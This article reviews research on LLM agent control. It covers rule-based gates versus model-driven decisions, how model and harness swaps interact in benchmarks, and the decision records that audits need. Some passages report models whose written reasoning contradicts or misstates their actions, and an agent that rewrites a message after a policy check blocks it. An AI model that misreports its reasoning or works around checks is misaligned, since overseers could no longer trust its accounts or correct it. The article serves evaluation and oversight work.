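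The gate could also do harm, because it relied on a model to match each request to a step. When another model reworded the requests, the matching was still about 98 percent accurate, but the share of flawless projects with the gate fell from 100 to 78 percent. In PM-Bench, a test in which the agent has to recognise from ordinary text when to act, a gate that enforced this matching lowered the 35B model's score from 63 to 55 percent. It refused about 22 actions per run, 17 of which were correct. A gate on an airline-service benchmark raised the larger model's success from 39 to 54 percent but made no difference to the smaller one, which rarely attempted actions that broke the airline's policy.

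### Knowing when to stop searching

In Sun's third experiment, the agent had to find passages containing the answer to a question. It started with three passages and could expand the set to six and then nine. A run succeeded if the answer was in the set when the agent stopped. For 50 "medium" questions, the relevant passage was outside the first three but within the first nine.

On these questions, the prompted model succeeded 12 percent of the time. A rule that stopped only when the same model's sufficiency score was at least 0.8 succeeded 86 percent of the time. These figures come from Sun's text. The results table gives 14 and 88 percent, but the 44 failures Sun logged for the prompted model match the 12 percent.

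The comparison makes the rule look more impressive than it is. An agent that always expanded to nine passages would succeed on every medium question, because Sun selected them that way. The prompted model did badly because it nearly always stopped at once, whatever the question. The rule's benefit is that it saves searches. Across the easy, medium and hard questions, it used about 1.2 extra rounds on average, compared with two for always expanding, but it missed roughly one in eight of the medium questions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the resources each search uses, and the agent also needs a model call to produce each score.

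This experiment is more useful as a test of replaceable signals. Sun kept the rule but replaced the model's score, first with a measure of how similar the question and passages were, then with a weighted mix of that measure and the score. Similarity alone succeeded on 90 percent of medium questions but used more rounds than the model's score. The mix succeeded on 94 percent, but a later replay with the same settings succeeded on 88 percent, so the ranking is uncertain. Sun could still trace each failure. In the mix's three medium failures, both signals were wrongly high, so changing their weights would not have helped much. In 40 of its 41 failures on hard questions, the search never found the relevant passage, which no stopping rule could have fixed.

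### Written reasons that don't match the action

In 28 of its 44 failures, the prompted model correctly wrote that the passages did not contain the answer, but stopped anyway. For example, when asked where a football coach came from, it wrote "Passages do not explicitly contain the answer" and stopped.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem in Qwen3.6-35B. When it wrongly repeated a finished step, it usually wrote that the step was done before writing a new booking line. This didn't happen when the agent acted through tool calls instead of lines of text, so the output format was probably part of the cause. In the diagnosis study by Yamin and colleagues, the error costs that models gave also explained their decisions poorly.

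These findings show that a model's written reasoning can describe a case accurately and still be a poor predictor of what the model does. Contradictions between the reasoning and the action are easy to detect, but the reasoning can also be misleading when the two agree. Suppose a refund agent writes that a customer has made too many claims, and refuses the latest one. The stated reason fits the refusal, but the model might have refused because the customer's message was rude. If a model can write a correct assessment and act against it, agreement between the two is weak evidence that the assessment caused the action.

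Stronger models probably contradict themselves less often, which would make their explanations more plausible without showing that they are true. With an explicit rule, an auditor can read the code that determines the choice and doesn't have to rely on a model's explanation of it. If the rule uses signals supplied by a model, the problem remains for those signals.

### Stronger models

Sun expects some of the gaps to narrow as models improve. *Bellman Language Models* tested this with Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 5.5 in simulated telephone support, comparing a policy written into the prompt with the same policy run as code. One test had 114 tasks:

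| Agent | Tasks solved | Model calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 31 | 18.4 |
| Qwen with the policy as a checklist | 69 | 23.1 |
| Qwen with the checklist and ready-made messages | 99 | 19.4 |
| Qwen with the policy run as code | 102 | 4.9 |
| Policy run as code, no language model | 90 | 0 |
| Opus alone | 111 | 17.0 |
| Opus with the policy run as code | 113 | 0.61 |

With a detailed enough prompt, Qwen did nearly as well as the code. Opus hardly needed the policy to succeed, but running the policy as code made the agent much cheaper. In a later test, the cost per conversation with Opus fell from 49 cents to about 1 cent. For a strong model on this kind of task, saving money is a better reason to use a rule than improving accuracy.

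The details of the policy mattered surprisingly little. With Qwen, the agent solved 97 tasks when it made the checks in a random order and 102 when it followed the calculated order. Most of the gain came from making every relevant check and not transferring the customer to a human too early.

A simulated coding task better isolates the effect of how decisions are made, because the true probabilities are known. A solver that used a language model's own probability estimates needed 29.9 minutes of work per task, while a model that made the choices itself needed 32.2 to 33.0 minutes. The model had the information it needed but used it slightly less effectively than the solver.

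These advantages didn't appear everywhere. When agents fixed bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library, the controller could determine only 15 to 22 percent of the turns in advance, because most of the work was writing code. With the controller, 19 of 63 runs succeeded, compared with 14 for the agent alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the controller could only recommend stopping, the coding agent followed the recommendation 6.5 percent of the time. On two retail benchmarks, the model alone solved most tasks, and adding controllers didn't improve the results.

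### The case for letting the model decide

Model-driven control has its best results in coding. *Dissecting Model Behavior through Agent Trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon's cloud division, tested an agent built as one simple loop in which the model picks every action. It compared the agent's results with published scores, mostly from the models' makers, for 66 combinations of a model and a coding benchmark. The published score was within the 95 percent confidence interval of the agent's result in 44 cases and below it in 17, so the simple loop matched or beat the published score in 61 of the 66. Four of the five exceptions were on a benchmark whose files accidentally included later versions of the code, which inflated some models' scores.

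This is good evidence that coding agents can perform well without elaborate control software. But the study didn't compare the loop with a decision rule, and the agents behind the published scores probably let the model choose as well, so the result doesn't show that a rule would make agents perform worse. The loop also had carefully designed tools that helped the model choose well without choosing for it. For instance, they rejected ambiguous edits and reported exactly what each successful edit had changed.

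Coding also suits this approach because bad edits are easier to detect and undo than bad refund decisions.

Models can also pursue goals that nobody listed in advance. In *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2026) let a model decide after each round of machine-learning experiments whether to refine the best solution, start a new line of work or stop. In a forecasting task, the first three rounds used well-known designs, and none beat the baseline. The model concluded that those designs didn't suit the task and set a new goal of using the relationships between the data series. The next round produced the first improvement. A search rule could have changed direction after three failures, but it could have chosen this goal only if someone had included it as an option.

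The model's decisions improved as it read more of the record. The forecasting error was 0.430 with no history, 0.424 with the last round and 0.417 with the full history. A fixed rule could use a long written history only if someone first decided which facts to extract from it. Even this agent had some rules, such as code that allowed the model only to refine or stop in the last 30 percent of rounds. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a simple statistical rule beat a language model at a two-way scheduling choice, so models don't have an advantage in every research decision.

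Rules also cost money to build and maintain. The controllers in *Bellman Language Models* ranged from 300 to 1,250 lines of Python, written by an AI coding agent under human direction. The telephone controller went through three versions, and its failures with Qwen fell from 20 to 12 to 5 per 114 tasks as the builders corrected the most common mistakes. At a saving of 48 cents per conversation with Opus, a controller that costs 1,000 dollars to build would pay for itself after about 2,100 conversations, excluding the cost of later changes. A busy call centre would reach that number quickly, but a small firm with unusual requests might not.

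Coding agents make rules easier to write, but people still have to decide what the rules should be. If a shop starts renting out equipment, its refund table may need new columns for deposits, damage and late returns. A model-driven agent might need only a paragraph of new instructions. That paragraph could also change how the agent treats ordinary refunds, so the shop would still have to test old cases.

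### End-to-end driving

Developers of self-driving cars have had a similar debate for years. In a modular system, separate parts detect objects, predict their movements, plan a path and control the car. An end-to-end system learns to turn sensor data into a path or steering commands, and its training optimises the final driving. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives the main argument for switching to end-to-end systems, which is that road situations vary almost without limit, so engineers can't write a rule for each one. It reports that models trained on millions of hours of driving respond appropriately to construction zones and emergency vehicles without explicit programming.

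The two designs overlap. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that many end-to-end systems have internal parts for different jobs but train them together. For this reason, *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) places UniAD, a well-known end-to-end model from 2023, close to a hybrid.

The self-driving system UniAD has a separate planner, which can be replaced without changing the rest of the system. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) kept UniAD's perception and replaced its learned planner with each of 16 textbook planners, testing them in 436 simulated scenarios built from recordings of real drives. The score, out of 100, combined progress along the route with safety and comfort. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 and the best textbook planner scored 41.8. Nine of the 16 did better than UniAD's planner and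 seven did worse, so whether replacing the learned planner with an explicit one helped depended on which explicit planner was used.

The best textbook planner gained most around stationary and oncoming cars. It gained nothing against cars that steered towards the vehicle, because it relied on UniAD's forecasts, which didn't include those manoeuvres. A refund rule can fail in the same way when it is applied correctly to a bad fraud estimate.

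Swapping the planner also helped explain crashes. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so Look attributes those crashes to UniAD's planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car and the cause remains unclear.

The experiment is strong evidence against UniAD's planner but only weak evidence against end-to-end driving in general. A newer learned system, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, higher than any of the textbook planners. The simulator also doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, and no simulated score can establish which design is safer on public roads.

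Combining the two approaches looks promising. Look cites a learned planner tested on another driving benchmark. When the other vehicles reacted to it, the planner scored 82.8 alone and 92.9 with rule-based refinement.

### Middle courses

Language-model agents can combine the approaches too. *StateM* (2026) divides a terminal task into stages, leaves GPT-5.5 free within each stage, and checks its work before letting it move on. One task is to set up a web server that updates when someone sends it new code. The ordinary agent could configure every component but failed all five attempts because it didn't reliably check that they worked together. StateM requires the agent to copy the code, change it, send it back and fetch the updated page before it can finish, but lets the agent decide how to set up the server.

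Salesforce sells a version of this arrangement in Agentforce, its platform for building business agents. The company says the earlier version let the model choose every action, and the same request could follow different paths on different occasions. In the hybrid version, generally available since February 2026, developers write a script in which some instructions run as code and others go to a model as prompts. Salesforce advises using code for anything developers can express as a rule, and the model for interpretation, judgement and conversation.

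In Salesforce's example of a bank transfer, code checks the account details, the transfer limit and the balance. The transfer action doesn't appear in the model's list of tools until every check has passed, so a customer can't persuade the model to use it early. Once it appears, the model can still choose whether to call it. A model also usually classifies the request first, which affects which part of the script runs.

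The company recommends relying mainly on the model for open-ended support, low-stakes questions and new products whose processes are still changing. It recommends rules where mistakes are serious or the firm needs a reproducible record. This advice is sensible, but it is a vendor's description of its product, not a measurement of how well the product works.

Salesforce also describes several ways developers can defeat these controls by accident. If the model sets the variable that opens a gate, the gate again depends on the model's judgement. If the gate stays open after an action, the model may repeat the action indefinitely. Code placed before the model's reasoning can run several times in one user turn, so an action there may write the same record more than once. If the model displays certain results directly to the user, the platform skips the code that should run after the model's reasoning.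 Someone reading the script would see any check in that code and could reasonably assume it had run.

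## How replacing one part changes the behaviour of the whole agent

A new decision module can pass all its own tests and still make the agent worse. Similarly, a correct check in Salesforce's hybrid scripts can fail to run because of a display setting elsewhere in the agent, and testing the check on its own would not reveal the fault.

The effect of replacing two parts of an agent is easy to predict if their separate effects add up. If a new module raises the share of refund claims that the agent handles correctly by 4 percentage points, and a new model raises it by 3, installing both would then raise it by 7. Statisticians call any departure from this sum an interaction. For example, the new module might raise the share by 4 points with the old model but lower it by 2 with the new one, perhaps because the new model's fraud estimates need recalibrating.

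### Crossing harnesses with models

Researchers have mostly measured interactions by running several models in several harnesses. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested four models (DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, MiniMax M3, Kimi K2.7 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B) in each of four general-purpose harnesses (OpenCode, Codex CLI, Pi CLI and DeepAgents). The six benchmarks covered software repair, command-line work, customer service, planning with very long inputs, multi-day office work and producing files with the right skills. DeepSeek wasn't tested on the last two because it couldn't process images.

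Each combination attempted every task four times. Tasks, tool permissions and resource limits stayed the same, while each harness kept its own prompts, tool formats and rules for retrying and stopping. The experiment produced 52,168 trajectories (records of complete runs), including those from two reference systems and a stress test.

The table shows how the percentage of successful runs changed on two of the benchmarks when Codex CLI replaced Pi CLI. LOCA-Bench requires the agent to work through very long inputs and leave a set of applications in an exact final state. SWE-bench-45 consists of 45 software repairs that would each take an experienced developer at least an hour.

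| Model | LOCA-Bench, Pi CLI | LOCA-Bench, Codex CLI | Change | SWE-bench-45, Pi CLI | SWE-bench-45, Codex CLI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 12.67 | 87.00 | +74.33 | 52.22 | 30.56 | −21.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.00 | 50.67 | +21.67 | 35.56 | 36.11 | +0.55 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 34.33 | 54.00 | +19.67 | 42.22 | 10.56 | −31.66 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.00 | 36.33 | +21.33 | 25.00 | 26.67 | +1.67 |

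On LOCA-Bench, the swap raised every model's score, but it raised MiniMax's by 52.66 points more than DeepSeek's. On SWE-bench-45, it lowered MiniMax's score by 21.66 points and raised DeepSeek's by 0.55, which is one extra success in 180 runs. A firm that tested the swap on software repair with DeepSeek would reasonably call it harmless. If another firm relied on that result and made the same swap with Kimi, it would lose three quarters of its successful repairs.

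Some results did carry over between models. The Shanghai researchers chose a harness for each of three models using only the results from the other two. They selected OpenCode every time, which was the best harness for MiniMax and Kimi and close to the best for Qwen. But three models are too few to predict much about a fourth, and the best harness also depended on the task. When the researchers increased the number of skills available from 200 to 900, MiniMax's score fell from 93 to 64 with OpenCode but rose from 85 to 90 with Pi CLI.

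### Valid completion and the interaction residual

An agent can fail by crashing or by finishing with a wrong result. To separate these, the Shanghai experiment measured a valid completion rate:

VCR = (1 / (|T| × R)) × Σᵢ Σᵣ Nᵢᵣ Vᵢᵣ

Here |T| is the number of tasks and R is the number of attempts at each. Nᵢᵣ is 1 if attempt r at task i ended normally and 0 otherwise. Vᵢᵣ is 1 if the attempt left a result that the benchmark could score and 0 otherwise. The valid completion rate does not depend on whether the result is correct, so a refund agent that refused every honest customer but recorded each refusal properly would have a rate of 100 percent.

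The interaction residual compares a combination's rate with what the averages of its parts would predict:

Δ(m, h) = v(m, h) − v(m, ·) − v(·, h) + v(·, ·)

v(m, h) is the rate for model m in harness h, averaged over the benchmarks, and a dot means an average over all the models or all the harnesses. For MiniMax in OpenCode, the rate was 91.68 percent. MiniMax averaged 74.28 across the harnesses, OpenCode averaged 88.49 across the three models that ran all six benchmarks, and the overall average was 78.98. Adding up the parts predicts 74.28 + 88.49 − 78.98 = 83.79, so the residual is about +7.9 points. MiniMax and OpenCode completed more runs together than their separate records would suggest.

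A residual near zero doesn't mean that the parts work together predictably. Kimi in Codex CLI had an overall residual of +0.1, but that figure combined −17.6 on SWE-bench-45 with +14.4 on LOCA-Bench. Residuals also depend on which models are compared, because the averages do. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared ten models in seven harnesses. Leaving Qwen3.8 out of that comparison changed the residual for GLM-5.3-Flash in the Goose harness from +4.62 to +1.92.

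Completion residuals also can't show how the model and harness interact to affect correctness. On the customer-service benchmark, nearly every run finished, so all the completion residuals were below 1 point. Yet success rates ranged from 23 to 51 percent, and each of the four models did best in a different harness. The same formula also works for success rates, and on LOCA-Bench it gives MiniMax in Codex CLI a residual of about +24 points.

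### Finishing every run without doing the work

Kimi K2.7's results on ClawMark, an office-work benchmark, show how much completion and success can differ. The score is out of 100 and includes partial credit.

| Harness | Valid completion (%) | Score | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 100.00 | 11.96 | 0.173 |
| Pi CLI | 99.25 | 11.93 | 0.056 |
| OpenCode | 88.00 | 70.36 | 3.217 |
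| DeepAgents | 53.25 | 58.65 | 9.745 |

The agent scored 11.96 with Codex CLI, where every run ended normally, and 70.36 with OpenCode, where 12 percent of runs ended abnormally. A firm that monitored only run completion and token costs would choose one of the two harnesses in which Kimi did very little of the work.

Kimi did well in OpenCode, and Codex CLI scored 61 with Qwen and 58 with MiniMax, so neither was generally bad at these tasks. The Shanghai researchers found that Kimi sometimes announced an action in its reasoning but then replied with neither a tool call nor visible text. This happened in 40.5 percent of the Pi CLI runs, 6.75 percent of the Codex CLI runs and none of the others. But within each harness, the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the rest, so these missing actions explain little of the gap. The low token use suggests that the agent stopped early, but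 it doesn't show why.

### Large effects and unpredictable ones

The main limit of these experiments is that a harness does many jobs. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists six: presenting observations, managing context, controlling the loop, carrying out actions, storing state, and verifying and governing the work. Replacing Pi CLI with Codex CLI changes all six at once. The model still proposes the ordinary actions in both, so the swap leaves most of the decision procedure in place. The results are good evidence that the parts of an agent interact, but they can't show how much changing the decision procedure would matter.

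*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) argues that on long tasks, the choice of harness often affects performance more than the choice between closely matched leading models. This is because the harness controls what enters the model's context, what is stored for later use, and which errors are reported back to the model. Published scores therefore can't be used to compare models unless readers know which harness was used for each.

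In one experiment, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 each attempted 100 software repairs, twice in each of three harnesses. The minimal harness had no retries or checks. The second compressed the context, simplified the tool descriptions and retried failed calls. The third, the full harness, added self-checks and the ability to return to an earlier state. Moving from the minimal to the full harness raised GLM-5.1's success rate by 13 points and the other two models' rates by 8.5. Changing the model within a harness moved the rate by 5 points at most. The variance across harnesses was 7.80 times the variance across models. In six of the nine comparisons of two models in two harnesses, changing the harness reversed which model did better.

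The ratio of 7.80 partly reflects the study's design, which used models of similar ability and harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate, and the paper doesn't present it as universal. Three of the six reversals also depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one success in 200 runs.

More importantly for replaceable parts, the harness had a large effect in this grid, and that effect depended little on the model. Each richer harness helped every model. About 88 percent of the variation among the nine average scores comes from the harnesses' average effects, and less than 10 percent comes from interactions between harness and model, including chance variation. An engineer who had tested the full harness with two of these models could have predicted fairly well what it would do for the third.

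Other comparisons disagree about the size of harness effects:

- *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites an experiment in which the choice of harness shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4.
- *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. Its statistical model had no interaction term, so a harness that helped one model by 20 points and hurt another by 20 could appear to have no effect.
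- *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three production harnesses across seven models and found that none led on average. Swapping them changed about as many outcomes as running the same agent again.

These results are compatible, because replacing one finished product with another is a smaller change than adding retries and checks to a harness that had none. They don't give buyers a general ratio to rely on. There is still a case for disclosure, because a harness with no average effect can work badly with a particular model.

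*Stop Comparing* proposes a "harness card" to accompany each score. It would list the running environment and its limits, the tools, context handling, retry rules, logs, checks and permissions. The paper accepts the alternative of testing every model in one standard harness as a valid way to rank models within that harness, but any standard harness may suit some models better than others. A firm deploying an agent needs results from its own harness in any case.

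### Switching off one mechanism at a time

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, came closer to isolating individual procedures. They first ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for 8,025 runs. The tasks covered clinical calculations, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data and using hospital websites. They then divided each score into separate effects:

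y(m, h, s) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m, h) + ε(m, h, s)

Here y is the average score of model m in harness h on run s, and μ is the overall average. α and β are the average effects of the model and the harness, γ is their interaction, and ε is the difference between one run and the average for that combination. Repeated runs help separate interactions from chance.

On average, the model accounted for 57.5 percent of the variance, the harness for 12.4, their interaction for 11.9 and run-to-run differences for 18.2. For the patient histories, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40 percent. For data processing, where agents rarely succeeded, run-to-run differences accounted for 40 percent. Anyone who compared single runs on that task could easily have mistaken chance for an effect of the swap.

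Much of the harness's effect on scores came from whether the agent gave an answer at all. On the calculations and patient histories, answer rates differed between harnesses by up to 54 percentage points. But on questions the agent answered in every harness, scores usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For the second part, the researchers built a simple harness with three mechanisms that they could switch off separately. One summarised old history when the context filled up, another kept a plan in front of the model, and the third listed all the tools directly instead of making the model search for them. The table shows how the score on the hospital-website tasks changed.

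| Version | Qwen3.6-35B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Full harness (score) | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Without summaries | −0.39 | −0.17 |
| Without the plan | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| With tools behind a search | 0.00 | −0.15 |

Removing the plan made no difference to Qwen's score but reduced GPT-OSS's to about zero. GPT-OSS also stopped sooner, with its median run falling from 176.5 turns to 63. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only 24 tasks. A team that tested the planning mechanism only with Qwen might have removed it as useless.

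The tool search shows how two working parts can fail together. After finding a tool, the model was supposed to call it through a special command. Both models often called it directly by name instead, and the harness rejected those calls. On the clinical calculations, this happened in 95 of Qwen's 96 runs. Qwen's score didn't change, but it used three times as many tokens.

The effect also depended on the harness. In the researchers' own harness, hiding the tools made no difference to Qwen's score on the website tasks. In Hermes, a publicly available harness, switching off tool search raised Qwen's score on 12 of those tasks from 0.17 to 0.50. The two searches probably worked differently, so a result for "tool search" in one agent may not apply to another.

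A mechanism also has no direct effect if it never runs. In the five publicly available harnesses, the agent summarised its history in only 2 to 5 percent of runs, so the researchers had to lower the input limit in their own harness to test summaries properly. Similarly, if fraud estimates were rarely missing in ordinary tests, testers would have to withhold some to test a decision module's fallback for missing estimates.

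None of the three mechanisms chooses the next action, so even this experiment doesn't replace the decision procedure itself.

### Moving decisions between the harness and the model

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, changed who makes the decisions. Their September 2026 experiment uses a simulated service for trade data that sometimes fails or returns duplicates. The agent has to download every page, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the clean records. The researchers defined three levels of harness responsibility:

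| Level | Harness handles | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Retrying, paging, cleaning and submitting | Almost nothing that affects the result |
| L1 | Paging and writing the final file | Whether to retry or skip after a fault |
| L2 | Only the connection to the tools | Everything else, including what to submit |

In a test with duplicate records, seven models each ran five times at L0 and five times at L2. At L0, all of them submitted identical data and scored 1.0, the maximum. At L2, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still scored 1.0, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0. An integrator could therefore replace GPT-5 with Llama at L0 and see no difference in the results. If an engineer later removed the retrying and cleaning code and left that work to the model, as at L2, the same replacement would lower the agent's score from 1.0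 to 0.

The weaker models' low scores at L2 may not reflect bad decisions, because at that level the model also had to write out the whole set of records in its submission. In a related test, Llama retrieved about 83 percent of the records when the harness wrote the submission, but submitted nothing useful when it had to write the submission itself.

L1 was supposed to isolate one decision, whether to retry or skip, but no model chose to skip in 120 runs. The researchers point out that more runs wouldn't help, because the effect of skipping can't be measured if models always retry. When they added a limit on requests, models skipped in 38 of 120 runs. But when the limit tightened partway through a run, a script that always retried lost more than any of the models did, so most of the loss came from the limit. A test of a decision procedure needs cases in which different choices lead to different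 results.

The four ready-made harness settings in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, differ in how the model receives its instructions and whether it reasons in writing before it acts. Changing only this setting moved one model's score by as much as 0.267, or 4 of 15 tasks. Chance differences between runs were about as large, so this is weak evidence of an effect.

### What to retest after a swap

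*Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of experiments that replace one decision procedure, explains why changing one part can affect the rest of an agent's behaviour. Withholding a tool changes what the agent can do next, a warning changes what it sees, and a restart changes its state and remaining resources. The review also distinguishes evidence for adopting a replacement from evidence that the new part makes better decisions, since a new part may be introduced alongside other changes, as Sun's scheduling rule was.

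A module's own test usually gives it a set of recorded cases and checks its choices. The resulting error rate is an average over those cases:

error rate = Σ_c P(c) e(c)

A decision module's overall error rate depends on how often each kind of case occurs and how often the module gets that kind wrong. Suppose a refund module makes mistakes on 1 percent of small claims and 10 percent of large ones. If 90 percent of the test claims are small, its overall error rate is 1.9 percent. At a firm where only 40 percent are small, the same module's error rate is 6.4 percent. Replacing the agent's language model can also change the mix of cases the module receives, because the new model can produce different fraud estimates from the same messages.

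Tests of single decisions also miss effects that build up over many decisions. Suppose a firm's staff can review 100 claims a day. The old module sends them 50 a day and the new one sends 150. Each extra referral may be sensible, but the backlog grows by 50 claims a day.

If the parts of an agent share a prompt, editing one part can change how an unrelated part behaves. *Instruction Bleed* (2026) tested an agent that scores how well job candidates match a position. Adding an irrelevant item to a shared rules file shifted the scores, although the scoring instructions had not changed. A decision module written as code avoids this problem, but the models that supply its signals may still be affected.

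After replacing a decision module, an integrator can start by running past cases through both versions. These cases can't show how customers would have responded to the new module's actions, because the recorded customers were responding to the old module's. So the integrator also needs to run the whole agent with the exact model, harness settings and tools it will use. Kimi's results are a good reason to measure completion, correctness and cost separately. The integrator also needs to deliberately test how the agent handles missing estimates, timeouts and unavailable actions.

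The comparison should include reruns of the old agent. If the swap changes 12 of 100 outcomes and a rerun of the old agent changes 10, most of the apparent effect may be chance. Detecting small differences requires many tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* notes that one run over 445 tasks can't reliably detect a difference below about 5 points. If the model changes at the same time as the module, testing all four combinations of old and new model and module shows whether the two interact. *Stop Comparing* recommends the same minimal design for models and harnesses.

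A supplier can't do all this testing in advance. Three models, four harnesses and five decision modules make 60 possible agents, without counting different settings. A useful test certificate would therefore list the combinations, settings and kinds of cases that the supplier tested. The integrator would still have to test its own combination, whether or not the law requires it.

Some guarantees about a module still hold when other parts of the agent change. If a proof covers every possible input, it doesn't matter how often each input occurs. For example, a supplier might prove that a module never approves a refund above 500 dollars, which would remain true with any language model. But the guarantee covers only what the module returns. The agent could still pay 600 dollars if the harness misread the amount, or if the model had another tool that could issue refunds.

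## Decision records and what an auditor can reconstruct from them

Suppose the refund agent refuses a 200-dollar claim in March and the customer complains in June, after the firm has replaced the decision module twice. To find out why the agent refused, an auditor needs a decision record, which stores the inputs to one decision, the procedure and version that made it, the result and any override.

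### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues work out what a record must contain from what an audit has to deliver. They write the auditor's verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action, c is the context in which the agent took it, ν is either "comply" or "violate", r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is the protection on the evidence. Each element depends on a different condition. The last column gives illustrative failures in the refund agent.

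| Condition | Element | What the auditor must be able to do | A failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | s | Reconstruct what the agent did | The log has a call to the payment service but not the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | c | Reconstruct retries, approvals and fallbacks | The log has the final refusal but not an earlier attempt to pay |
| Policy checkability | ν | Determine whether the action broke a rule | The log has no field for a manager's approval |
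| Responsibility attribution | r | Trace the action back to whoever started it | The log names the payment tool but not the agent that called it |
| Evidence integrity | σ | Detect changes to the record | An employee can edit an entry without leaving a trace |

A record can meet four of these conditions and fail the fifth. In Nian and colleagues' example of an office agent, the log might contain the query for customer records and the email that followed, but omit that a policy check blocked the agent's first email, that the agent rewrote it, and that a person approved the second version. Without a record of those steps, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a problem or found a way around the check.

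Evidence integrity has four levels. At level 0, people can change entries undetected. At level 1, they can only add entries. At level 2, each entry includes a hash of the one before it, a short value computed from that entry's data, so changing an entry breaks the later links. At level 3, digital signatures let an outsider verify the entries without relying on the firm's system. Even then, a firm that holds its own signing key could rewrite the record and sign the new version, unless someone outside the firm has a copy of an earlier hash.

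### One missing field

A rule such as "refunds above 500 dollars need approval" can be checked only if the record has the necessary fields. Nian and colleagues state this as a proposition. If F is the set of fields that a policy π requires, and L is the audit record, then

π(L) = ⊥ whenever some field in F is missing from every relevant entry

where ⊥ means undecidable. The proof is short because they define a policy as decidable only when the record supplies all its required fields. The practical consequence is still important: if the log's format has no place for a field, adding more entries won't help.

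In the refund example, suppose each entry contains the claim, the fraud estimate and the outcome, but no rule version. The rule in force in March refused claims with a fraud estimate above 0.10, and the log shows that this claim had an estimate of 0.15 and was refused. The auditor applies the March rule and also gets a refusal. But a module with a threshold of 0.12 would have left an identical entry, and so would an old version that someone had forgotten to replace. The match therefore doesn't show that the agent followed the March rule, and the same problem affects every other claim in the log.

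The auditor would learn more from a mismatch. If the agent had paid at 0.15, the payment must have departed from the March rule, although a legitimate override could explain it.

The proposition is also stricter than some cases require. A 200-dollar refund complies with the approval rule above whether or not anyone approved it, so the missing approval field doesn't matter for that refund. The proposition therefore works better as a warning about log design than as a test of each entry. It covers only policies that software can check from recorded fields, which excludes a policy such as "treat customers fairly".

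### What a replaceable module adds to the record

Replacing a module creates several new ways for two similar claims to end differently. The record needs enough fields to distinguish them:

| Field | Example | What an auditor can't determine without it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure and version | Threshold rule, version 7 | Which rule ran |
| Parameters | Refuse above 0.10 | Whether someone had changed the threshold |
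| Signals and their sources | Fraud probability 0.15, with the model's version | Whether a new rule or a new estimate changed the outcome |
| Rejected options | Pay; pass to a person | Whether the module could have chosen a review |
| Reason for any switch | Router classed the claim as ordinary | Why this procedure was in control |
| Override | None | Whether the module or a person made the final decision |

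A version label is weak evidence by itself, because an engineer can edit a file without changing the label. Storing a hash of the code and parameters fixes this, provided the firm also keeps the old files so that the auditor can run them.

A decision record should include the reason each rejected option was rejected. Suppose the expected-cost module sends a low-risk claim to a person because the day's refund budget has run out. Without that reason in the record, an auditor might conclude that the module had malfunctioned.

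The override field needs a value even when nobody intervened, because an empty field could mean either that no override took place or that the agent failed to record one. Nian and colleagues raise the same problem for retries and approvals, and suggest that each phase may need explicit start and end markers.

A firm can store the prompt, reply and model version of a model-driven agent too. But such an agent may have no explicit threshold to record, and its list of rejected options exists only if the model writes one. As Sun's search experiment showed, what a model writes can contradict what it does. (Even with a separate module, an auditor needs a further test to establish that the module named in the record really determined the outcome.)

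### What records cost, and what recovery can restore

Keeping such records adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report results for Aegis, a tool developed by members of their group. Aegis checks each tool call against a set of policies before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for human review, and stores a signed entry. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds and 99 percent of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to reply. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls.

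Privacy is probably a bigger problem than delay. A detailed record of refund claims contains a lot of personal data, and Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this can conflict with privacy rules that require firms to collect as little as possible. Aegis's records are also incomplete. They show which component made a call, but not the full chain of agents and people behind it. Because Aegis works at the level of tool calls, it would record a 200-dollar payment but not the options that a module inside the agent had rejected.

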